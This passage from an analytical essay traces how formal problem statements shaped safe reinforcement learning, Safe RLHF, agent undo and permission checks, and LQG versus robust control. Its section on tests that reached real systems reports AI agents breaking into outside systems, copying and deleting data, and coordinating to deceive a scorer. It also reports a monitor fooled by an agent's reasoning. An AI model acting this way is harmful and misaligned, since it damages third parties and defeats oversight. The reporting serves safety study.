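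Differences in the effort required may explain the pattern. Researchers can easily change a cost limit from 25 to 0 and rerun existing tasks. Wagner and colleagues used seven tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, while Eckel and colleagues used three and added a simple environment of their own. To study lasting damage, researchers would need environments in which damage persists. To study forgotten harms, they would need a safety score that differs from the cost signal the agent receives, like the hidden scores Leike and colleagues used in 2017. Both are possible within a constrained MDP, but the standard tools include neither. This fits the idea that a formalism steers research by making some studies easier than others.

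Several papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range of current problem statements. They are not a random sample and don't show how common each problem statement is.

- Wagner and colleagues require a finished policy that never enters an unsafe state.
- Wendl and colleagues limit the expected cost in every episode, including those during training.
- Keswani and colleagues limit the average cost of the worst episodes.
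- Mestres and colleagues limit the probability of harm.
- Cordiano and colleagues limit the probability that a system ever leaves a safe set.

Researchers still study safe exploration, and they use different constraints. But in all five papers, the designer must say in advance which states or events are unsafe.

Research on irreversible harm also continued, mostly with different tools, such as the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work and the tasks Shaik and Venkataraman built. Constrained agents in those tasks got caught in permanent traps. The benchmark has no equivalent, because every episode begins with a working robot.

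## Language-model agents and failures outside all three framings

In 2019 and 2020, around the time Safety Gym appeared, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah publicly debated what "safe exploration" should mean. Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, joined in. The debate was about agents that decide how to explore, as agents built on language models now do whenever they work on a long task.

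### Two kinds of exploration

Shah distinguished two kinds of exploration. In exploration across episodes, the training algorithm tries unusual actions so that the agent does better in later episodes. The ε-greedy rule is an example, because a person wrote it and the policy has no influence on it. In exploration within an episode, the policy gathers information it needs for the current task. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, would go and check how much health a certain monster had in the current game.

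Hubinger argued that learned exploration raises a different problem. Adding random exploration to a policy is safe on average if the policy is safe on its own and random actions do little harm in its surroundings, and checking this is ordinary engineering. That argument fails when a single policy both explores and pursues its goal, because it explores only in ways that serve the goal it has learned, which may be the wrong one. Suppose a system trained in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it may search for the arrow very efficiently, but its learned goal does not lead it to test whether its designers wanted the arrow or the exit.

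Shah replied that the two problems seemed almost unrelated and should not both be called safe exploration. In machine learning, the term already meant avoiding accidental mistakes, for example by training a self-driving car without a single collision, and engineers can use their own knowledge to prevent such mistakes. Hubinger thought "accident" was too vague because it is unclear whose intentions count, and he proposed defining safe exploration as better exploration across episodes. He also saw constraints as largely another way to write down the objective. Ray expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without them, and expected the two kinds of exploration to merge. Hubinger answered that the two would still differ in whether the training process rewards the exploration.

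Shah's objection kept the terms clear, and it describes Safety Gym correctly, because the cost rate measures harm across all of training. But it also meant that Hubinger's problem did not count as safe exploration under any of the three formalisms.

### From robots to chatbots

The constrained formalism moved to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but does not give the user what they asked for.

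Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge the two qualities separately. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Their original goal was a hard constraint:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y .$$

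They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ is a margin that the designer sets. They enforced this limit with the Lagrangian method.

The switch to an average matters more here than in Safety Gym, where cost is never negative. In Safe RLHF, very harmless answers have negative cost and can offset harmful ones. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 19, the average is 0, which satisfies the constraint with $d=0$.

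In practice, the method worked well on Alpaca-7B, the model Dai and colleagues chose. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a set of prompts that included many designed to provoke harmful answers. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, that means winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

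These gains also reflect new data, because researchers added prompts on which the model had failed in earlier rounds. A comparison with fixed penalties is a better test of the formalism. Dai and colleagues tried seven penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable penalty on both helpfulness and safety. Judging the two qualities separately also helped. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

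The method came directly from research on robots. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes applying PPO-Lagrangian, one of the algorithms tested in Safety Gym, to a language model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) cites the Safety Gym paper for this algorithm and explains that the added cost turns the usual MDP of RLHF into a constrained one. Jiaming Ji, the first author of Safety-Gymnasium, also worked on Safe RLHF. In this case, researchers clearly reused a problem statement they already had algorithms for. By August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could call the result the "standard constrained RLHF objective".

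Its successors repeat criticisms that the robotics literature had already made:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, the approach that Safety Gym's designers had argued against.
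- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to using the average cost because it can hide rare catastrophes. They want the new model to be less likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. But their training condition adds up the improvements across the distribution and ignores any deterioration. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 1, while the new model's answers have a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 50 in the rest. The total improvement is 0.99, so the new model could pass even though its worst answers are far worse. The method lets the designer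 give more weight to the worst answers, which reduces this problem. In their experiments, it produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF and stayed competitive on helpfulness.

The analogy with robots also has limits. In robot tasks, moving faster increases reward but can cause collisions, so reward and safety conflict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that a language model trained only for helpfulness still beat its starting model on harmlessness in 61% of comparisons. If helpfulness and harmlessness often improve together, a formalism built around their conflict may describe only part of the problem.

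Safe RLHF also covers only single answers. The model receives a prompt, writes a reply and stops, so its reply can't change the situation it faces next. During training, its harmful answers reach only scoring models and paid annotators. An agent that runs commands for hours can change the situations it faces later and can do harm outside the training process.

### Tests that reached real systems

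In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a secret to find. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were part of the exercise. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

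| Model | How it dealt with its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy | Entered unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised the mistake |
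| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon the task and could not | Entered outside systems |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from Mythos 5's run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

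Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs of a real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to write that its target might be real, which it did in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share in which it continued to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it abandon its original route every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

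A larger incident took place at OpenAI in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at the company studying it and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, each meant to work alone, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

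### What the three formalisms would have recorded

In a hacking test, breaking into a computer is the assigned task, so the designer of a constrained MDP has to make the cost of a break-in depend on whose computer it is. Anthropic's prompts did not make that distinction, and nobody expected the models to reach outside computers. A cost function written for these tests would probably have stayed at zero while the models broke into real systems.

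A designer who foresaw the danger could assign a cost to any contact with a system outside a fixed list. But software would still have to detect the contact and judge it correctly. Anthropic tested one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. A learned cost model that reads an agent's reasoning could fail in the same way.

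The requirement to be able to return would probably have missed the harm too. The natural home state for such a test is a fresh copy of the test environment, which the evaluators can restore whatever the agent has done. The requirement would detect more if the state also included the outside world. A company might recover deleted records from a backup, but it cannot take back data that a stranger has copied. To plan how to avoid such losses, the agent would need a model of systems that its designers did not expect it to encounter.

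A risk measure applied to the score gives the agent no reason to avoid cheating. Suppose an agent with an impossible task scores 0 if it follows the rules and has a 5% chance of scoring 1 if it cheats. Cheating has the higher mean score, 0.05 compared with 0, and the two options tie at 0 both in the worst case and on the average of the worst 5% of runs. Failing the test is the only bad outcome the score measures, so no amount of risk aversion makes honesty look better.

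All three formalisms assume that the designer knows where the environment ends and which signal marks harm. Anthropic was wrong about where the environment ended, and OpenAI's agents crossed a boundary that was supposed to separate them. Hidden scores like those of Leike and colleagues would not remove the assumption, because someone must write them, and they can cover only what the designer knows the agent might affect.

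The simplest objection is that these were failures of isolation, which ordinary security work could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that they would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but isolation doesn't cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

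The incidents also don't show that the choice of constrained MDPs in 2019 steered researchers away from this kind of failure, because neither rival formalism, as researchers normally used it, would have caught it.

### A test is not a training run

Unlike the agents in safe exploration research, the models in these tests had already been trained, and their parameters did not change in response to what happened. In Shah's terms, they explored within an episode. The conditions were also unusual, because the evaluators had asked the models to carry out attacks and had switched off safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

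Some evidence links such behaviour to training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks whose flaws made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring did so in 38% of runs. However, a broader, milder form of biased reasoning did not become more common as training progressed, and Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

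The OpenAI incident also blurs the distinction between the two kinds of exploration. Shah had pointed out that policies cannot normally influence exploration across episodes, because the algorithm controls it. But agents in separate runs used their message board to share what they had learned, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help others. The agents organised this exploration across runs themselves, without any training step. It fits Ray's prediction that the boundaries between episodes would weaken, although he was thinking of how agents learn, not of agents messaging each other.

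### Undo and permission

Designers of software for agents are considering reversibility again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether the agent can reverse them. It takes the idea from databases, where programmers have long paired each step of a lengthy transaction with another that compensates for it. Other projects start from reinforcement learning. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policies and Grinsztajn and colleagues' classifier as earlier ways to measure reversibility.

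POLAR checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It uses a handwritten list of which tools undo which others to build a sequence $\pi$ of steps that would reverse the action. Each step $u$ gets a score between 0 and 1, and the weakest step determines the result:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8. For example, if the only way to reverse a booking involves a fee that lowers the score to 0.7, POLAR blocks the booking.

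Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six language models and three kinds of business. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations. For an airline, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. For a shop, five of the six got worse, one by 0.24. The shop results are consistent with an earlier warning from Safety Gym's designers that a reversibility rule would forbid useful irreversible actions, but the experiment does not establish the cause. The scores measure task completion, so they do not show whether POLAR prevented harm.

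*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo. The agent needs approval for the last three. Restoring the earlier state exactly requires a full record of it, permission to put it back, and certainty that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even a perfect backup can do damage, because restoring it may overwrite later work. In the paper's experiments, restoring a whole file after an agent's mistake also erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

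They applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack on the agent to a particular action, and their rules would have required approval for all 29. A simple rule that asks before any change to data would have caught 18. Their rules would have caught the other 11 only because they treat web pages the agent reads as a possible route for leaking information. Their rules and the simple rule would each have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. The classes are less certain, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched the existing list when Sufi reviewed a sample of tools with AI assistance.

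Most agent software still has no way to undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse effects on the outside world. *ChronoMem* (2026) can restore an agent's memory to an earlier version but does not undo the agent's effects on other services. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) reviews methods from 2025 and 2026 that return an agent's working environment to an earlier state. These methods help only if someone has saved that state.

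Researchers are also studying when agents should ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives a model an instruction and a proposed action, and the model must decide whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows how an agent can stop asking. In its example, a user tells an agent to delete a minor file without checking first. The agent saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions", and can then apply that note to much riskier work.

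A similar check might have limited the damage in some of Anthropic's incidents. The company's coding product has an automatic mode that reviews each action and asks the user after it refuses three in a row. Anthropic estimates that this mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

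Unlike a cost function, the new reversibility checks treat the unknown as dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi put any unrecognised action in the highest class, and POLAR blocks an action if it can't find a way to reverse it. This could protect the flowerbed on the delivery robot's route even if nobody had thought of the flowerbed, though it would also cause more interruptions. But such a check covers only the actions that pass through it, and OpenAI's agents found each other through a shared service that nobody had intended for communication.

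## Control theory and the missing stability margin

Control engineers faced a similar question decades earlier, because their standard formalism left out model error. From about 1960, theorists concentrated on linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which finds the best controller for a system whose model is exactly right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that such a controller can fail when the model is wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. LQG control therefore has no guaranteed stability margin, meaning an amount of model error that a controller is certain to survive.

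### The optimal controller

Consider an autopilot. The state $x$ contains the aircraft's angles and speeds, $u$ is the command to the control surfaces, and $y$ is what the sensors measure. LQG control assumes that

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+w,\qquad y=Cx+v,$$

where the designer knows the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the disturbances $w$ (such as gusts) and sensor errors $v$ are Gaussian noise. The controller must minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost:

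$$J=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\int_0^T\left(x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru\right)dt .$$

The first term penalises deviations from the desired state and the second penalises control effort.

The best controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a copy of the model and correcting it whenever the sensors disagree with its prediction. A feedback rule then multiplies the estimate $\hat x$ by fixed gains:

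$$\dot{\hat x}=A\hat x+Bu+K(y-C\hat x),\qquad u=-G\hat x .$$

The designer can compute $K$ and $G$ separately, and the combination is still optimal. The method also handles many sensors and actuators at once, while older methods mostly dealt with one feedback loop at a time.

### Gain and phase margins

Feedback can make a system unstable if corrections are too strong or arrive too late. Engineers have long used two numbers to measure how close a feedback loop is to instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. If one cycle of the critical oscillation takes one second, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows an extra delay of a sixth of a second.

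*Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications that require stability margins for piloted aircraft. The margins have to cover modeling errors, wear, manufacturing differences, and maintenance mistakes.

LQG designers had some reason to think that optimal controllers had good margins automatically. Let $L(j\omega)$ be the factor, in size and timing, by which a signal of frequency $\omega$ returns after one trip around the loop. The loop is on the edge of instability when this factor equals −1, because the correction then reinforces the error that it should cancel. In 1964 Kalman proved that if an optimal controller with one input measures the full state, then

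$$|1+L(j\omega)|\ge1\quad\text{at every frequency.}$$

The margins follow from this inequality. If the real loop is $m$ times as strong as the model, it reaches the edge of instability when $L=-1/m$. This value satisfies the inequality only if $|1-1/m|\ge1$, which for positive $m$ means $m\le\tfrac12$. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain rises by any amount or falls by less than half. A phase shift of $\varphi$ can bring the loop to the edge only if $|1-e^{j\varphi}|=2\sin(\varphi/2)\ge1$, which requires a shift of at least 60 degrees.

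In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, Safonov and Athans (1977) extended the guarantee to systems with several inputs. The phases of all the inputs can shift at once, by up to 60 degrees each, without destabilizing the system. But the guarantee still required measuring the full state, and Lehtomaki and colleagues note that installing enough sensors to do this is often impossible or too expensive.

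### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle asked whether any guarantee survives when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. His example has two states and one sensor:

$$\dot x=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}m\,u+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}w,\qquad y=x_1+v .$$

The designer believes that $m=1$. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, the disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal gains are then

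$$G=f\,(1\;\;1),\quad K=d\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

If the controller could measure both states, the system would be stable whenever $mf>2$. With $q=1$, $f$ is about 4.24, so $m$ could fall to about 0.47 or rise without limit, as the theorem guarantees.

With the filter there are four states, two real and two estimated. Stability now requires, among other things, that

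$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(m-1)df>0 .$$

The second condition requires $m$ to be below $1+1/(df)$. With $q=\sigma=1$, $df$ is about 17.9 and the limit is 1.056. The first condition requires $m$ to be above 0.875, and the full stability test raises that lower bound to 0.92.

| With $q=\sigma=1$ | Controller measures both states | Controller estimates them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stable gain | 0.47 | 0.92 |
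| Highest stable gain | No limit | 1.06 |
| Extra lag before instability | 62 degrees | 9 degrees |

An actuator that responds 6% more strongly than expected is therefore enough to make the optimal controller unstable. As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, both limits on $m$ approach 1. When $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough to cause instability. Small values of $q$ and $\sigma$ don't help much, because $df$ is always above 16, which keeps the upper limit below 1.0625.

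Doyle pointed out that designers had often lowered the penalty on control effort or assumed stronger disturbances as informal ways to make a controller less sensitive to error. In this example, both changes worsen the margins. He added that the problem also occurs in systems that are stable without control.

### Why optimality did not protect against model error

The average in $J$ covers gusts and sensor noise, but $A$, $B$ and $C$ stay fixed. The objective omits failures caused by model error, such as $m$ differing from 1, so a controller that tolerates such error scores no better on $J$ for doing so.

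An error in $m$ also differs from the noise that the formalism includes. A gust does not depend on the controller's commands, but an error in $m$ adds a disturbance of $(m-1)Bu$, which grows with those commands and feeds back through the loop. The filter still predicts the effect of the commands with $m=1$. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the old guarantee would hold if the filter's model changed along with the real system, but in practice the filter's model does not change.

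They considered Doyle's example extreme, but found a published LQG design with a phase margin below 10 degrees. Such a controller can look reasonable in a plot of its behaviour over time, so a designer who tests it only on the assumed model may miss the weakness.

Even the guarantee for full measurements, which comes from Kalman's inequality, depended on the convenient assumption that time is continuous. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that in discrete time, an optimal controller that sees the full state can also have an arbitrarily small gain margin.

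### How long the field neglected margins

*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) dates the neglect of stability margins from 1959 to 1975. During those years, academic theorists developed methods that guaranteed stable or even optimal control if the model was accurate enough. Most textbooks treated the phase margin only as an aid for estimating how a system would respond. By 1975, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods.

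Some researchers had warned about this. Horowitz kept the older approach in a 1963 textbook, but few people read it. In 1971 Rosenbrock and McMorran objected that LQG theory left out the need for an adequate margin when several loop gains change together. That year Athans, a leading proponent of LQG control, said that dealing with modelling inaccuracy was the most pressing need.

Failed applications had more effect. In a classified design study for the Trident submarine, on which Athans consulted, an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that the system became unstable when one of its two actuators reached its limit. An actuator at its limit does less than the controller commands, which is like a fall in gain. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. In December 1975, Wong and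 Athans wrote in *Closed-Loop Structural Stability for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Systems* that despite an explosion of LQG results, "the robustness properties have been neglected".

This history supports the claim that formalisms steer research better than anything in safe exploration. Engineers already had a measure of the failure that the formalism omitted, but it dropped out of new researchers' training. Part of the problem was easy to solve once someone tried, since Wong had worked out much of the basis for stability margins for systems with several inputs in a master's thesis by June 1975. Mathematical tools from the 1960s later proved useful, but control theorists had thought they were suitable only for nonlinear systems.

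However, Safonov was Athans's student and helped bring about the change that he and Fan call a revolution, so their account may exaggerate how bad things were before it. Going back to classical methods also would not have revealed every weakness, because the military specifications tested each loop separately while holding the others at their normal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a system with two inputs in which each loop, tested this way, can tolerate an unlimited increase in gain. Yet one version of the system becomes unstable if slightly more than 8% of the first command leaks into the second actuator with the opposite sign.

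Practising engineers still paid attention to margins. Doyle (1996) recalls in *Robust and optimal control* that LQG had relatively little effect on practical feedback design, and that critics often cited its failure to address gain and phase margins. The neglect was mainly in academic theory, while aircraft still had to meet the same specifications whatever method the designer used.

### Robust control

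The problem of controlling a system with an uncertain model is older than the name "robust control". *A historical review of robust control* (Dorato, 1987) traces the name to 1972, while Safonov and Fan trace it to a 1976 paper. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), Doyle's counterexample led to considerable work in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins.

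Doyle had suggested a repair within LQG, which was to add fictitious noise when designing the filter. This makes the filter less accurate on paper but can make the whole system more tolerant. If his example is changed so that the disturbance enters only through the actuator, and the designer sets its intensity to one million, the system stays stable for gains from 0.52 to 6.05. The designer gets this margin by deliberately misdescribing the noise. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that the method can recover the full guarantee only for certain systems, and only at the input or the output, not necessarily both.

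H-infinity control instead changes the objective. Let $T(j\omega)$ describe how strongly a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ affects the error. For a single disturbance and a single error, LQG minimises an average over frequencies, while H-infinity control limits the peak:

$$\|T\|_2^2=\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|T(j\omega)|^2d\omega,\qquad \|T\|_\infty=\sup_\omega|T(j\omega)| .$$

The peak matters because model error acts like an extra loop around the system. If $\|T\|_\infty$ is below 2 and the unmodelled part returns at most half of any signal that enters it, the signal shrinks on each trip around the loop and the system stays stable. This is the small-gain theorem, one of the tools from the 1960s.

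George Zames introduced the H-infinity approach to control in 1981. The first general solution, in 1984, produced complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1989) gave much simpler formulas, using the same kind of matrix equations as LQG. The paper's main controller approaches the LQG controller as the permitted peak grows.

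Counterexamples were only part of the reason for H-infinity control. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) states only that the lack of a guaranteed margin partly motivated it. Limiting the peak also has a drawback, because it assumes that noise is always at the worst frequency. Doyle later wrote that this assumption would seem misguided if it did not let designers treat noise and model error together.

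Engineers now combine the two objectives. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with a hand-tuned controller for keeping a detector aligned. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so the designers added an H-infinity limit.

### The tie to risk-sensitive control

Robust control is also closely related to the exponential criterion that Jacobson applied to linear systems in 1973. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that among the controllers that satisfy an H-infinity limit, the one that maximises a quantity called entropy is exactly the long-run risk-sensitive controller.

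Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, uses an identity that explains why aversion to risk can protect against a wrong model. If $\mu$ is the designer's probability model and $J$ is now the cost of a single run, then

$$\tau\log\mathbb E_\mu\left[e^{J/\tau}\right]=\sup_\nu\left\{\mathbb E_\nu[J]-\tau D(\nu\|\mu)\right\}.$$

The left side is the exponential criterion with $\beta=1/\tau$. On the right side, an opponent replaces $\mu$ with a worse model $\nu$, but incurs a penalty of $\tau$ for each unit of relative entropy $D$, which measures how much the two models differ.

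The earlier gamble had a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. With $\beta=0.05$, the opponent raises the chance of nothing to 60%, which reduces the mean reward to 40. The penalty for changing the model adds about 42, which gives the same total of 82 as before. As with CVaR, an outcome with zero probability in the original model still has no effect.

Petersen turned this into a design method and tested it on a system with an uncertain parameter. The standard LQG controller performed slightly better when the model was exactly right, but the new controller performed much better over the whole range of possible errors.

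Jacobson's 1973 solution was for controllers that measure the full state, which already had good margins in continuous time, so it was not an overlooked answer to the missing margin. Peter Whittle published the version for incomplete measurements in 1981, after Doyle's counterexample. Still, the connection shows that two lines of research had worked on closely related mathematics for years before anyone demonstrated that they led to the same controller.

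### What the LQG formalism made possible

Doyle's proof relied on the precision of the formalism he was criticising. Because LQG theory specifies a single best controller for each model and cost function, he could calculate that controller and show exactly when it fails. A loose collection of design rules would not have allowed such a proof. Kalman's inequality also follows from optimality, and the simplest H-infinity solutions came from returning to LQG's tools.

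Researchers still disagree about the value of the original guarantee. In 1996 Doyle wrote that the margins for controllers with full measurements "were of no practical value" and called the idea of guaranteed margins a bit silly. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), on a rolling oscillation in aircraft, relies on the same guarantee. On its aircraft model, an alternative design had margins just as large, but only the optimal feedback rule guaranteed a 60-degree phase margin at the input for every flight condition.

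In 1978, Doyle advised designers to check the margins of each controller that uses a filter, as classical engineers had always done. Lehtomaki and colleagues likewise defended LQG as a reasonable starting point for designers willing to revise the result several times. This check does not require a new formalism, but the designer has to know that the optimum may be fragile.

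## How strong the evidence is that formalisms change research outcomes

The history of control theory is a single case, and people who helped change the field wrote much of that history. Machine learning provides more quantitative evidence, because researchers test their methods on shared datasets and report the scores. This evidence shows that research has concentrated on fewer methods and datasets, and that the choice of test can change which method looks best. But nobody has compared a field with what it would have done under a different formalism, so the claim that formalisms change research outcomes is plausible but unproven.

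Most of the measurements also concern benchmarks, which add tasks, data and software to a formalism. Two very different image datasets can share one formalism, in which a program predicts labels for unseen examples and researchers score its accuracy.

### How methods narrowed after 2012

Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. They interviewed 45 people, including industry researchers and programme managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to AI. The rate of new papers on deep learning surged in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

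Their explanation is that researchers gain recognition mainly by beating the best existing score, and the safest way to do that is to improve the current best method slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

By their own chronology, however, benchmarking was not sufficient to produce the monoculture, though it may have been necessary. DARPA introduced benchmarking in the late 1980s, and several families of methods competed under it for about 25 years. The field narrowed only after researchers had large datasets and graphics processors fast enough to train big networks. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989, but 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Technology companies then invested heavily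 in this approach.

Cause and effect may also run in both directions. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and researchers found it harder to judge these networks in any other way because they were hard to understand. Dotan and Milli had suspected a similar feedback loop.

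These figures are counts of methods, but the claim is that formalisms steer which failures researchers study. The closest evidence on this is a change in how papers report results. Earlier papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which made methods that learned from little data look better. Tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced these plots, so a method that needs far more data no longer looks worse.

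*From inference to prediction* (2026) finds a similar shift in other sciences, comparing each technique's growth with that of the discipline that uses it. Since 2015, deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole, while linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to estimate how one factor relates to another, have stagnated or fallen behind. Logistic regression remains strong in medicine, which has its own standards for validating results. This fits the idea that evaluation standards influence the choice of method, although medical researchers also ask different questions.

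### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers who work on the same task rely on the same datasets. Their source was Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to tasks and datasets. They analysed 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets in 133 task communities, such as image generation. As a measure they took the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a community uses dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, and $\bar x$ is the average over its $n$ datasets, the coefficient is

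$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar x}.$$

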